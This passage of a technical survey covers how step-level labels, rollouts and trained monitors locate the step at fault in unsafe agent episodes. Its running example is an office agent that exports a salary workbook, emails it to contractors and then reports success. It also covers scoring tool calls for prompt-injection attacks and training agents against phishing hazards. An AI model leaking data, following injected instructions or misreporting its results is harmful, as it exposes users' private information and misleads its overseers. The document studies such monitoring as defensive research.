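If the model gives a step 0.9, the step adds 0.11 to the loss when the label is 1 and 2.30 when it is 0. When similar beginnings have different labels, the loss is lowest if the model gives the average of those labels.

Training can go wrong when one label is much more common than the other. When Xiong and colleagues applied the hard rule to solutions from a small model, 70.2% of the steps were labeled correct, so a scorer could do well by approving almost everything. They dropped some of the correct steps until the two labels were equally common. Agent episodes are probably even more lopsided, because most of what an agent does is harmless. Their scorer also writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the verdict matches the label.

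### Right in itself, or likely to end well

A step's score can mean either that the step itself is right or that the episode is likely to end well from there. PRM800K's annotators judged whether steps were right, while rollouts measure how likely a good ending is. In the salary leak, the office agent starts with a 0.7 chance of a safe ending.

| Step | Chance of a safe ending afterwards | Rise in risk | Hard label with eight rollouts |
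|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the workbook | 0.7 | 0 | Good |
| 2. Read it | 0.7 | 0 | Good |
| 3. Export it | 0.5 | 0.2 | Good (99.6% of the time) |
| 4. Pick the list | 0 | 0.5 | Bad |
| 5. Send the email | 0 | 0 | Bad |
| 6. Report success | 0 | 0 | Bad |

The blame for a step is how much it raises the risk, which is the reinforcement-learning advantage with its sign reversed. A low score therefore does not make a step blameworthy. Steps 5 and 6 score 0 only because the agent was certain to leak the salaries once it had picked the list.

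The hard rule will almost always mark the export at step 3 as safe and step 4 as the first bad step. Half of the rollouts from step 3 end safely, so the chance that all eight leak is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. All the rollouts from step 4 leak.

Xiong and colleagues criticise the hard rule because it gives the same label to a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% and a step that lowers it from 60% to 55%. One of their alternatives marks a step as bad if the chance of success after it, divided by the chance before it, is below a threshold. The export lowers the chance from 70% to 50%, a ratio of 0.71, so a threshold of 0.8 would mark the export as bad.

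Labels based on changes are noisier, however. Reading the workbook leaves the risk at 0.3, but with eight rollouts before the step and eight after it, the estimated risk would rise 39% of the time. A scorer trained on many episodes can average out such errors because soft labels are correct on average. The hard rule's error on the export would remain, because it is almost always in the same direction.

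### When a different agent completes the episode

Rollout labels also depend on which agent produces the rollouts. If a more careful agent takes over and always checks the recipients before sending anything, its rollouts from step 4 end safely, so the hard rule marks step 5, the email itself. If the agent that takes over always picks the list with contractors, every rollout from step 3 leaks, and the rule marks the export.

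*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in mathematics. Rollouts place the error too early when the model is too weak to finish a correct solution, and too late when it is strong enough to notice a mistake and repair it.

Ding and colleagues compared labels based on eight rollouts per step with human labels of the first error, using a benchmark of 3,400 solutions. The noise ratio was 56.2% when Llama 3.1 8B generated the rollouts and 51.8% with the maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the labels that placed the first error too early were on problems the model could rarely solve.

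SCAN reduces this noise by concentrating on problems that the model usually solves, using soft labels for the last two steps before the first bad one, and dividing those labels by the model's overall success rate on the problem. In the salary leak, the export would get a label of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, instead of 1. This cuts the noise to 19.1% for Llama and 29.4% for Qwen, although the remaining labels cover easier problems.

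Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K. Across seven completing models, the two sets of labels agreed on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, and larger models did no better than small ones trained for mathematics. Xie and colleagues then had a judge read the successful rollouts, and counted a rollout as a failure if it succeeded only by openly correcting the step in question. Agreement rose to between 66.7% and 71.0%.

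They regard any dependence on the completing model as an error, because a line of mathematics is right or wrong no matter which model continues from it. For a monitor, the dependence can be useful, because someone supervising the office agent wants to know what that agent is likely to do next. The same agent should therefore write the rollouts, and those in which it catches its own mistake should count as safe, because it would avoid the harm in practice too. But the labels may become outdated when the agent changes.

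### ToolSafe: labels from requests and tools

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, built TS-Guard, a model that scores each tool call just before it runs. TS-Guard reads the user's request, the history, the tool descriptions and the proposed call, then rates the call 0 (safe), 0.5 (potentially unsafe or controversial) or 1 (unsafe). It also judges whether the request is malicious and whether the call results from an attack. Mou and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 2,193 labelled calls, giving a third of the reward for each of the three judgements it got right.

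Their benchmark, TS-Bench, has another 7,188 calls for testing, from three existing collections. Mou and colleagues labelled each collection by different rules:

- **AgentHarm (731 calls):** Experts marked which tools were harmful. In a malicious task, calls to those tools get 1 and all other calls get 0.5. Every call in a harmless task gets 0.
- **Agent Security Bench (5,237 calls):** Calls to attack tools get 1 or 0.5, depending on how aggressive the tool is. Calls to ordinary tools get 0.
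- **AgentDojo (1,220 calls):** Calls that carry out an injected instruction get 1 if they change the environment. Mou and colleagues left out those that change nothing, because their effect was ambiguous. Calls that serve the user's task get 0.

The middle rating is for steps that enable harm. In one AgentHarm task, a user asks the agent to make a fake video of two politicians and post it as real. Making the video gets 0.5, and posting it gets 1.

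The next table gives F1 scores out of 100, first with ratings of 0.5 counted as unsafe and then with them counted as safe.

| Collection | TS-Guard, 0.5 = unsafe | GPT-4o, 0.5 = unsafe | TS-Guard, 0.5 = safe | GPT-4o, 0.5 = safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 90.2 | 84.8 | 55.9 | 63.9 |
| Agent Security Bench | 94.8 | 63.0 | 77.4 | 51.6 |
| AgentDojo | 86.2 | 56.6 | 68.3 | 79.1 |

TS-Guard is clearly ahead when a score of 0.5 counts as unsafe, but the AgentHarm result is weak evidence of how well it judges single steps. Under that scoring, every call in a malicious task is unsafe and every call in a harmless task is safe, so a model only has to recognise a malicious request. A model that flagged every call would score 83.6.

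When 0.5 counts as safe, GPT-4o does better on two of the three collections. AgentDojo has no labels of 0.5, so TS-Guard's drop there comes from its own ratings. It rated about 37% of the unsafe calls at only 0.5. When 0.5 counts as unsafe, GPT-4o flags every unsafe call on AgentDojo but also many harmless ones, so its accuracy is only 55.7%. Mou and colleagues observe that an injected instruction in the history often makes a model suspicious of ordinary calls.

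Their rules cover malicious users and outside attacks, but not an agent's own mistakes. In the salary leak, the employee's request is harmless and nobody attacks the agent, so all six steps would be labelled safe. Such labels would not teach a scorer to flag the export or the choice of list.

### Learning risk from whole-episode labels

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, do without step labels. They argue that risk often builds up over several steps, which makes it costly and sometimes misleading to label one of them. They train their scorer only on whether each episode as a whole was safe or unsafe. After each step it estimates

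qₜ = P(the episode is unsafe | steps 1 to t)

TRACES runs the episode through an open language model that is separate from the agent. It records that model's internal activity at each action and compares it with eight patterns learned from other episodes. A small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the episode, then turns this information into a risk score.

The training loss has three parts:

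- **Final verdict:** The estimate after the last step should match the episode's label.
- **Partial episodes:** In a safe episode, every estimate should be close to 0. In an unsafe one, the estimates should approach 1, but early steps count less. The weight of step t out of T is wₜ = [max(0, (t/T − ρ)/(1 − ρ))]^γ, where ρ sets the point at which the weights start to rise and γ sets how sharply they do.
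- **Order:** In an unsafe episode, the model pays a penalty unless a later step gets a higher risk score than an earlier one by a set margin.

This design makes the scores hard to use for assigning blame. With ρ = 0.5 and γ = 1, the weights for the six steps of the salary leak would be 0, 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Training therefore pushes the score towards "unsafe" most strongly at step 6, which caused none of the harm. Step 3 has zero weight, so the leak does not raise its score, while safe episodes that contain the same export still push the estimate towards 0, even though the true risk at that point is 0.5. The order penalty also makes scores rise during unsafe episodes whether or not each step added risk.

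The scores are more useful for ranking episodes that are still under way. Li and colleagues trained TRACES on 60% of ATBench's 1,000 episodes and tested it on 20%. They measured how often it gave an unsafe episode a higher score than a safe one after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the steps. It did so 82.2% of the time on average, compared with 62.9% for the best competing method and 50% for guessing. But this version raised an alarm before the last step in only 47.5% of the unsafe episodes.

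A simpler version of the method gave every step the label of its episode. In principle, this teaches the model the average risk after each step, because the rest of the recorded episode acts as a single rollout. Its ranking score was 74.2%, compared with 77.9% for the full method with the same language model. The simpler version raised early alarms in 86.9% of unsafe episodes, but only 56.6% of its early alarms were correct. The full method raised early alarms in 41.4% of unsafe episodes, and 75.9% of its early alarms were correct.

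Some of what TRACES learns is specific to the training data. On the security part of another benchmark, ASSEBench, its ranking score was 96.9% after training on similar episodes and 69.7% after training on ATBench. One of its eight patterns appears when a tool returns irrelevant web pages and the agent continues anyway. Of the steps that matched this pattern most strongly, 96.7% came from unsafe episodes. The pattern may be a useful warning sign, but this figure doesn't show that the irrelevant pages caused the harm.

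In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent sets up a payment without confirmation at the end of a ten-step episode. The risk score rises sharply at step 6, as the agent moves to more sensitive operations, which gives a supervisor time to intervene. However, Li and colleagues don't compare such rises with step labels in their tests, so it is unclear how often the score rises at the step at fault.

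*Error Trace Regression* presents a method for locating the faulty step in failures of any kind. The method measures how unusual each step looks compared with steps in healthy episodes, then combines this with the step's position to estimate the probability that the episode is bound to fail. On household, research and shopping tasks, it found the root-cause step with a sensitivity of 0.81, compared with 0.47 for a method based on the probability of each step and 0.23 for judging by the final outcome.

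Sensitivity counts the faulty steps that a method finds, but it doesn't show how many sound steps the method wrongly flags, which a developer would then have to check. The approach also depends on faulty steps being unusual. The office agent exports the whole workbook in 60% of its runs, often without causing a leak, so the export might not stand out.

### Reading scores out of a trained agent

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, get step scores without training a scorer. Many agents have already gone through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Comparing the model before and after this training therefore shows which actions it came to favour. Oh and colleagues call the result the progress advantage:

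A(s, a) = β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

π is the trained model's probability of taking action a in situation s, π_ref is the same probability under the reference model that training started from, and β is a constant that sets how strongly training kept the two models close. A positive score means training made the action more likely. In practice, the formula gives each token a score, and the step's score combines the scores of its tokens.

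Oh and colleagues prove that this formula gives the exact reinforcement-learning advantage if training has produced the best possible model under its objective. This holds even when tools and users respond unpredictably. But nobody can easily check whether a published model meets that condition, and companies often don't release the exact model they started training from.

The starting model can matter a great deal. In a test with the puzzle game Sokoban, Oh and colleagues used the scores to choose one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. They chose a successful attempt every time with the true starting model, but with a substitute from the same family, their success rate was only 4.1 percentage points higher than choosing at random.

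The method still helped published agents with their tasks. Averaged over four benchmarks, choosing the best-scored of eight attempts raised Gemma4-4B's success rate from 33.1% for an average attempt to 38.8%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate rose from 54.7% to 62.1%. Oh and colleagues chose the best way of combining the token scores for each task, which favours their method somewhat. However, they report that one fixed way still beat the alternatives. On Who&When, they blamed the step with the lowest score. On failures by the hand-built system, this was about as accurate as AgenTracer's model, which was trained specifically to find faulty steps.

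These tests measure progress on a task, not safety. Suppose training rewarded the office agent for getting summaries to the finance team and raised its probability of choosing the list with contractors from 25% to 50%. The natural logarithm of 50%/25% is 0.69, so the step that made the leak certain would get a positive score. Detecting unsafe steps this way would require an agent whose training had also penalised harm.

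### What carries over from mathematics

The loss function, soft labels and balanced training data work for agents as well as for mathematics. Deciding what a label should mean is harder. A wrong line in a proof is wrong whatever follows, but an enabling step may be harmless in most continuations. If the office agent picked the list with contractors only one time in ten, 90% of its exports would do no harm. The export would then raise the risk from 0.06 to 0.1, so its share of the blame would fall from 0.2 to 0.04 even though the export was the same.

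Scorers for mathematical reasoning usually train only on the first error, since later steps may depend on it. This works less well for agents. Qi and colleagues found that many agent mistakes turn out to be harmless, so a scorer that treated every episode as lost after its first mistake would raise many false alarms.

Labelling by outcome also hides near misses. Ding and colleagues note that rollout labelling assumes that a solution with the right answer contains no wrong steps. If the office agent happens to email the whole workbook to the finance staff list, the episode counts as safe, though the company would want to know about the near miss.

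Rollouts are also much easier to produce in mathematics than for agents, because they consist only of text. At eight rollouts per step, a ten-step solution needs 80, yet Ding and colleagues produced 197,000 training examples in 374.5 GPU hours. An agent's rollouts also need an environment that can be restored.

Finally, harm is usually rarer than a wrong answer. Suppose a step raises the risk of a leak from 1% to 30%. The hard rule would almost never mark that step as bad, because all eight rollouts would have to leak. A rule that marked a step as bad if any rollout leaked would mark too many. In the salary case, at least one of eight rollouts from step 1 would leak 94% of the time, so this rule would usually mark finding the workbook as bad. Soft labels avoid both errors, but measuring a rare risk takes far more than eight rollouts per step.

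## Checking whether the labels agree

Two sources of labels can disagree about an episode because they are designed to detect different things, or because at least one is wrong. The table applies seven sources to the salary leak, where step 3 was the export, step 4 was the choice of list, and step 5 was the email. The third column gives the answer each source would produce if it worked perfectly.

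| Source of the label | What it looks for | Correct answer | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Decisive step | Step 3 | Step 4, which looks more serious |
| Judge reading the transcript | Decisive step | Step 3 | Step 5, where the damage becomes visible |
| Correcting steps in order, with one rollout each | Decisive step | Step 3 | Step 1, because a fresh try is safe 70% of the time |
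| Letting the agent decide each step again | Point of commitment | Step 4 | Step 3, if the few redraws of step 4 all happen to leak |
| Leave-one-out attribution | Text that led the agent to write the email | The employee's request, among others | The agent's later reasoning, which repeats the request |
| Shapley value with fresh decisions | Each step's share of the added risk | 0.3 for step 3, 0.4 for step 4 | A larger share for step 3, if there are few rollouts |
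| Scorer trained on hard rollout labels | First step after which no rollout ends safely | Step 4 | Step 2, because salary data look sensitive |

The correct answers differ because the definitions differ, so better annotators or more rollouts would not make them match. The mistakes are measurement errors, which better methods can reduce. A single agreement figure combines both sources of disagreement. In this episode, a perfect annotator would never agree with a perfect test for the point of commitment, but one who wrongly marked step 4 always would.

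### Failures with no step to confirm

Replay can't confirm a label if the episode has no step of the kind replay tests for. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 596 failures by a small Llama agent on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. At every point in each failed run, they checked whether the task's reference actions could still bring the database to the correct final state. In 66 failures (11.1%), one of the agent's own changes, which they call the decisive step, had made that state unreachable. In the other 530, the task was still possible when the agent stopped.

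Their decisive step is closer to a point of no return, which is step 5 in the salary leak. An episode with no point of no return may still contain a step that would have saved the episode if corrected, such as the one where the agent gave up.

No human had marked the step at fault in these 596 episodes. Where replay found no decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif labelled the point where the agent gave up (its hand-off to a human or its last tool call). The 11.1% therefore reflects how this agent fails and doesn't measure how often people choose the wrong step. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* compares human labels with replay more directly. It used one annotator, and most of that person's labels missed the drop in the agent's chance of success.

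The share of failures with a confirmable step depends heavily on the agent and the task. For one Llama agent, it was 36.4% on airline tasks and 2.3% on retail tasks. When Naagarajan and Streif varied the agent on airline tasks, it ranged from 0% to 35.3%. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, it was 87.4% on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench.

The share of failures with a confirmable step also depends on the check used. For a coding agent, one check applied the reference repair after each step and ran the program's tests, and it found a confirmable step in 7.6% of failures. The figure rose to 52.4% with a check that counted a run as beyond repair once the reference patch no longer applied.

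### High scores without reading the episode

An agent usually gives up at the end of an episode, so a rule that always names the last step will often match a label placed where the agent gives up. On three groups of τ-bench failures, Naagarajan and Streif found that this rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. These figures don't hold for every benchmark, since the same rule is right only 12% of the time on the hand-built system's failures in Who&When, where people chose the labels.

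A GPT-4o judge scored below the rule on all three groups. In 18 of the 32 longer runs from one group, it chose one of the first two steps, apparently because it searched for an early root cause. Naagarajan and Streif then tested how much of this kind of disagreement came from the definition. They told another judge, Mistral Small 24B, that when an agent gave up, the label marked the point where it gave up. Accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one group of airline failures and from 5% to 31% on another, and every answer that had been correct stayed correct. The original wording therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the judge's apparent error on the first group and about a quarter on the second.

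To correct for position, they score three rules that ignore the content of an episode: always name the first step, the middle step or the last step. They pick the best rule on a random half of the episodes and measure it on the other half, because a rule picked and tested on the same episodes would look too good. They repeat this over many random splits. A method's positional lift is then

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule

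A judge that finds 50% of the labelled steps has a lift of 38 points if the best rule finds 12%, and −46 points if the rule finds 96%. A judge with a negative lift may still have read the episode carefully but looked for a different kind of step.

Rules that pick a step by its position lose most of their advantage over random guessing when the labels come from replay. On 38 failures with a confirmed step, the best such rule was right 44.2% of the time and random guessing 42.5%. Random guessing scored this high because most of the runs were very short. The sample is too small to rank methods, but it suggests that the high scores for picking the last step came from the labelling convention.

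Naagarajan and Streif applied the correction to 30 combinations of a method and a benchmark. After they allowed for the number of comparisons, six gains remained, all by judges looking for errors in mathematics. None of the methods they ran on agent episodes had a reliable gain.

Some published results on Who&When hold up when compared with the best position rule. Naagarajan and Streif used the reported accuracies for this comparison because they could not rerun the systems that produced them. RAFFLES and CORRECT are two other methods for finding the faulty step.

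| Part of Who&When | Best position rule | Clearly better | Not clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated teams | First step: 15.9% | RAFFLES 51.6%, AgenTracer 42.9% with the task's answer and 37.3% without, CORRECT 38.1% | Best original procedure 25.4% |
| Hand-built system | Last step: 12.1% | CHIEF 29.3%, RAFFLES 27.6% | AgenTracer 20.7%, CORRECT 17.2%, best original procedure 8.6% |

Three rules may be too few. On the generated teams' failures, a rule that always names the second step is right 26.0% of the time, slightly more often than the best original procedure. The three specialised systems are still much more accurate than that rule.

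### Other cues that give the answer away

Position is one of several cues that can reveal a benchmark's answer. Xu and Gao built a word-based classifier that found planted faults without comparing steps, and they propose four tests for such cues.

One check is to restrict the input. If a predictor can find the labels from only the agents' names, or from one step at a time, a judge could score well without checking the episode for inconsistencies. In the Aegis benchmark, the task is to identify all the faulty agents in a conversation. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% on one common measure, and blaming every agent scored 49.2%.

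Another test moves the cue and leaves the error in place. In the text-game episodes from *Who&When Pro*, where the recorded reasoning stopped at the planted error, Xu and Gao moved the stopping point by adding a filler sentence to every later step. Three general-purpose judges had correctly named the old stopping point in a total of 536 answers, and only one of those answers changed to the new stopping point. Rewording the reasoning at the faulty step also made almost no difference to the two judges they tested this way. These judges did not seem to depend on the cues that had given small trained models nearly perfect scores.

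Xu and Gao also check how a judge does on the episodes that a simple predictor gets wrong. On AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and the word-based classifier each found the right step in 82 of 163 failures, but only 36 of those failures were the same. GPT-4.1 found the right step in 46 of the 81 failures that the classifier got wrong.

The last test changes the mix of episodes or the measure. Planted faults make up 66.3% of AFTraj's test failures. If they made up less than 63.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro would take first place from a trained classifier, even with both methods' answers unchanged. On Aegis, GPT-4.1 scores 20.7% and blaming every agent scores 1.5% under a stricter measure that requires naming exactly the right set of agents.

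### Judges against each other and against replay

Language models agree with each other more than half the time, but they still often disagree. The training data for *ReCast*, a method for finding faulty steps, include 1,496 failed episodes that average 26 steps. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each named a root cause for every failure.

| Result of the vote | Episodes | Share |
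|---|---|---|
| All valid answers named the same step | 766 | 51.2% |
| Two of three named the same step | 346 | 23.1% |
| Sent to people for review | 384 | 25.7% |

When all three judges gave a valid answer each time, two of them chose the same step in about 59% of cases. Canale and Soulis measured similar agreement, 62%, among the 13 newer models in their online-shop test. Some of this disagreement comes from randomness in each model. When they ran GPT-6 Luna twice with the same prompt, it chose the same step both times in 74% of the failures.

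Judges can all agree and still make the same mistake. A scorer trained on the voted and reviewed labels from *ReCast* found the human-labelled step in 45.4% of Who&When's failures by generated teams and 33.3% of those by the hand-built system. The same method reached 91.4% on *Who&When Pro*, where both the training and the test labels came from planted faults. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, including length, but the gap shows why matching one kind of label is weak evidence that a scorer will match another.

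Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by how often each chose the step most popular with the other models, and separately by how successful its proposed repairs were when tried. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step most often, in 87% of failures, but came eighth for repair. Grok 4.7 was third for agreement and first for repair. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.43.

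The 0.43 correlation is weak evidence that consensus and repair measure different abilities. With only 13 models, two unrelated rankings could correlate this strongly by chance. The repair ranking is also unstable. When Canale and Soulis split the failures into random halves and ranked the models on each, the two repair rankings correlated at only 0.47 on average. The 0.43 measures how similarly consensus and repair rank the models, not the share of consensus steps that were correct.

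For individual failures, corrections at the consensus step raised the agent's success rate by 48.1 percentage points more than repeating its original action did, compared with 30.5 points for corrections at other steps. Choosing the consensus step may not have caused the better result, because models may agree most on failures that are easy to repair.

Correcting other steps can also work well. In the late-delivery complaint that ended with an inadequate email at step 43, nine models replaced the email. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 instead told the agent to look up an order at step 34. Their correction raised the agent's success from none of five rollouts to three of five, a gain of 60 percentage points. Two of the models that replaced the email achieved the same gain. A benchmark that accepted only step 43 would give the two Claude models no credit.

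Canale and Soulis still think labels are useful for studying why agents fail. If an agent skips the company's policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step could save the task, but only a label would record that the trouble began at step 5.

### Where an error starts and which step people blame

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026; not the HINTBench team) looked for the origin of each failure, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final result. Separate copies of Claude each read one complete episode and labelled it without seeing the human labels. The researchers then compared the origins Claude identified with the decisive steps people had marked in 88 Who&When episodes.

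| Origin compared with the human label | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Same step | 40 |
| Earlier | 37 |
| Later | 11 |

If labels one step apart count as a match, agreement rises from 40 episodes to 52, or 59%. On this measure, agreement was 66% for the short episodes from generated teams and 45% for the longer ones from the hand-built system.

When the origin came before the step that people marked, a plan or list of facts usually contained a wrong assumption, and the marked step acted on it. Wang and colleagues regard these cases as compatible with the human labels, because an origin and a decisive step are different things. This seems generous, because if correcting the plan would have saved the task, the plan was the earliest decisive step and the annotators should have marked it. But in some episodes a second, independent fault contributed to the failure, so correcting the plan alone might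 not have been enough. Only re-running the episodes could show which explanation applies.

The researchers checked the 11 later origins by hand. In most of them, people had marked a real error that the agents later repaired, while a different error went uncorrected. The Who&When definition may again be partly responsible, because a literal reading of it can count a repaired error as decisive. The study has no figures for agreement with a second annotator, so some of the mismatches may also be Claude's mistakes.

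A text search of the raw logs, done without Claude's labels, found a problem that neither kind of label captures well. In 26 of the 58 episodes from the hand-built system, a content filter at the model provider crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of those, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed the agent in charge in 4 of these 25 episodes and another agent in the other 21. An agent may have made a serious mistake before the crash, but a benchmark that requires each label to name an agent can't record that the program produced the final answer.

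### Training scorers on different labels

Researchers can also compare labels by training a scorer on each kind and testing the resulting scorers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison for mathematics. The paper is from Alibaba's Qwen team, not the group behind Who&When.

The human labels came from PRM800K. For the judge labels, Qwen2.5-72B checked every step of 860,000 solutions. For the rollout labels, the researchers generated eight completions from each step of the same solutions. They tested whether the trained scorers could find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there was none. They also had the scorers choose the best of eight solutions to a problem, and counted the choice as a success if its final answer was right.

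| Training labels | Samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Choosing among eight (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The order reverses between the two tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between a step that is correct and one that is likely to lead to a correct answer. A scorer can do well at choosing among eight solutions by predicting which answer is correct, even when the reasoning is flawed. They also found that many existing scorers gave their lowest score to the step containing the final answer, which suggests that the scorers had learned to judge the result more than the reasoning.

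The reversal is small. When choosing among eight solutions, the three scorers were within one percentage point of each other, and all did slightly worse than taking the most common answer, which was right 66.2% of the time. They differed much more in finding errors. The comparison between judge and rollout labels is fairer than the one with human labels, because the scorers for judge and rollout labels were trained on the same solutions.

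Rollout labels did worst on hard problems. On GSM8K's school-level problems, the rollout-label scorer had the highest F1 of the three, at 74.0. On Omni-MATH's competition problems it scored 19.8, against 36.1 for the judge labels and 44.3 for the human labels. It also wrongly flagged errors in almost half of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, which fits Ding and colleagues' finding that rollouts from a weak model place errors too early.

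The researchers kept only the solutions for which the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of the data. A scorer trained on this smaller set found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels.

The ranking may differ for agents, whose transcripts can leave out facts a judge would need, such as who is on a mailing list.

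### How to run an agreement study

None of these studies applied all five kinds of label (human, judge, attribution, replay and blame-sharing) to the same episodes, and none set out to label unsafe episodes. A study that did both could proceed as follows.

1. Choose the episodes before looking at any labels. Most should be unsafe episodes that arose naturally, from several agents and kinds of task, in environments that researchers can restore. Report planted faults separately. Add safe episodes, because without them a method that always finds a culprit would pay no penalty. About 100 unsafe episodes would give an agreement rate near 50% a margin of error of 10 percentage points, and a margin of 5 points would take almost 400.

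2. Fix the outcome check, the division into steps and the definition. Annotators and judges should label the same sense of "the step at fault". If the study needs both the decisive step and the point of commitment, they should label each separately. They also need a way to mark several steps, an interval for something the agent failed to do, a cause outside the agent, or no step at all.

3. Collect the labels independently. At least two people should label every episode without seeing a model's draft, and some should work without knowing how it ended. Run each judge twice to see how often it agrees with itself. Trace influence to parts of the context as usual, but compare the results with step labels only where a part belongs to a particular step.

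4. Re-run the episodes from every step that any source named, and from a few others chosen at random, in case everyone missed the cause. For each step, compare a correction with a placebo replay. With 20 rollouts of each kind and four steps per episode, 100 episodes would need 16,000 rollouts. Where the result is too uncertain to identify a step, record that instead of forcing a label.

5. Report both exact matches and labels within one step of each other, along with what chance would produce. Two people choosing at random from six steps would agree exactly 17% of the time and within one step 44% of the time. With 60 steps the figures fall to 1.7% and 4.9%. Labels that cluster raise chance agreement further. If two sources each name the last step 80% of the time, they will both name it in 64% of episodes even if their choices are unrelated.

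6. Score simple rules on the same episodes, including the first, middle and last step and the best fixed step number. Give a predictor one step's text at a time to look for other cues. Choose any such rule or train any such predictor on different tasks from those used to test it.

7. Keep the disputed episodes and publish the original labels. Ask each person or judge to label a disputed episode again using the other's definition. If one source marked the export in the salary leak and another the choice of list, and both mark the export when asked for the decisive step, they disagreed about the definition. If they still differ, look for a misread fact, an overlooked step or an uncertain replay result. Some cases will remain unresolved, and removing them would make the sources appear to agree more than they do.

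## Using step labels to train agents and to stop them in time

A developer who trusts a wrong step label loses some time looking in the wrong place. The same label does more damage when a training method or a monitor acts on it. Suppose a judge blames step 6 of the salary leak, where the agent reports success. Training on that label would teach the agent to leak the salaries without mentioning it, and a monitor trained on it would raise the alarm only after the email had been sent. A label that is too early, such as step 2, would make a monitor also block harmless attempts.

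### Penalising the episode or the step

Developers often train agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and a reward function scores each attempt. If attempt i scores Rᵢ, and the group has mean μ and standard deviation σ, every token in that attempt gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Training then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

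Suppose a leak scores −1 and any other ending scores 0. Over 100 fresh tries the mean is −0.3. Leaving out the division by σ, every step gets −0.7 in the 30 tries that leak and +0.3 in the other 70. Training therefore punishes the agent 30 times for finding the workbook, which did no harm. It also rewards the agent 30 times for exporting the whole workbook, because the file happened to go only to finance staff. Over many tries these errors average out:

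| Action | Times taken | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Find the workbook | 100 | 0 |
| Export the whole workbook | 60 | −0.2 |
| Export only the summary | 40 | +0.3 |
| Pick the list with contractors | 50 | −0.3 |
| Pick the finance staff list | 50 | +0.3 |

A penalty on the whole episode moves the agent in the right direction, but slowly, and even more slowly when harm is rare. If only one attempt in 100 leaked, a group of eight attempts would contain no leak 92% of the time, and the agent would learn nothing about leaks from that group.

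Penalizing chosen steps can train an agent faster, but what it learns depends on which steps the labels mark. The next table assumes that training succeeds completely and that each penalty affects only the step it is applied to.

| Steps penalised | What the agent learns | Leaks in 100 tries | Summaries delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | To hold back an email that would leak salaries | 0 | 70 |
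| Steps 1 to 5 | To refuse the request | 0 | 0 |
| Steps 3 and 4, by how much each raises the risk | To export only what the request needs, or pick a safer list | 0 | 100 |

Punishing only the sending does not reduce the careless exports. The agent still copies the salary sheet in 60 tries, and in 30 tries the finance team gets nothing. If the company later gives the agent a shared folder, its training does not discourage it from putting the salaries there. Punishing every enabling step also prevents the leaks, but only because the agent stops doing harmless work.

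In practice the difference is smaller, because many training methods pass a penalty back to earlier steps. A penalty on the sending step can therefore act partly like a penalty on the whole episode.

### Rewards for whole episodes

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, use both kinds of signal to train agents that talk to simulated dementia patients. Each turn earns credit if it reduces the patient's distress or resistance, and the dialogue as a whole earns credit for its quality. A judge also checks each dialogue once for safety violations, such as coercing a patient who is becoming more upset. If it finds none, turn t keeps its performance credit Pₜ. If it finds one, every turn gets the same penalty:

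Aₜ = −λ

The aim is to stop an agent from making up for a safety failure by doing well elsewhere. But training then penalizes the turns that calmed the patient as much as the one that broke the rule. Also, an unsafe dialogue is certain to rank below every safe one only if λ is greater than 5, because Pₜ can be as low as −5.

Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion: Training Capable and Safe Computer-Use Agents*, apply a similar rule to agents that work through a screen, mouse and keyboard. (The τ-bench study with a similar title is by a different team.) They add hazards such as fake pop-ups and phishing pages to ordinary tasks that the agent can still complete safely. A program checks for the hazard after every action, and the episode's score is

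r = task score × s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T

where sₜ is 0 if the agent triggers the hazard at step t and 1 otherwise. One mistake therefore makes the whole score 0, even if the agent later undoes it.

Kang and colleagues used this rule to select demonstrations for the agent to imitate. Their reinforcement learning came afterwards and covered only ordinary tasks, so the study doesn't show what a whole-episode safety penalty does in reinforcement learning. It does show what different kinds of safe example teach. The researchers had 2,199 demonstrations of ordinary tasks, 460 in which the agent avoided a hazard and finished the job, and 81 refusals. They trained each version for the same number of steps:

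| Demonstrations | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.03% | 6.70% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.19% | 13.00% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.48% | 67.70% |
| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 43.21% | 66.70% |
| All three kinds | 49.72% | 66.30% |

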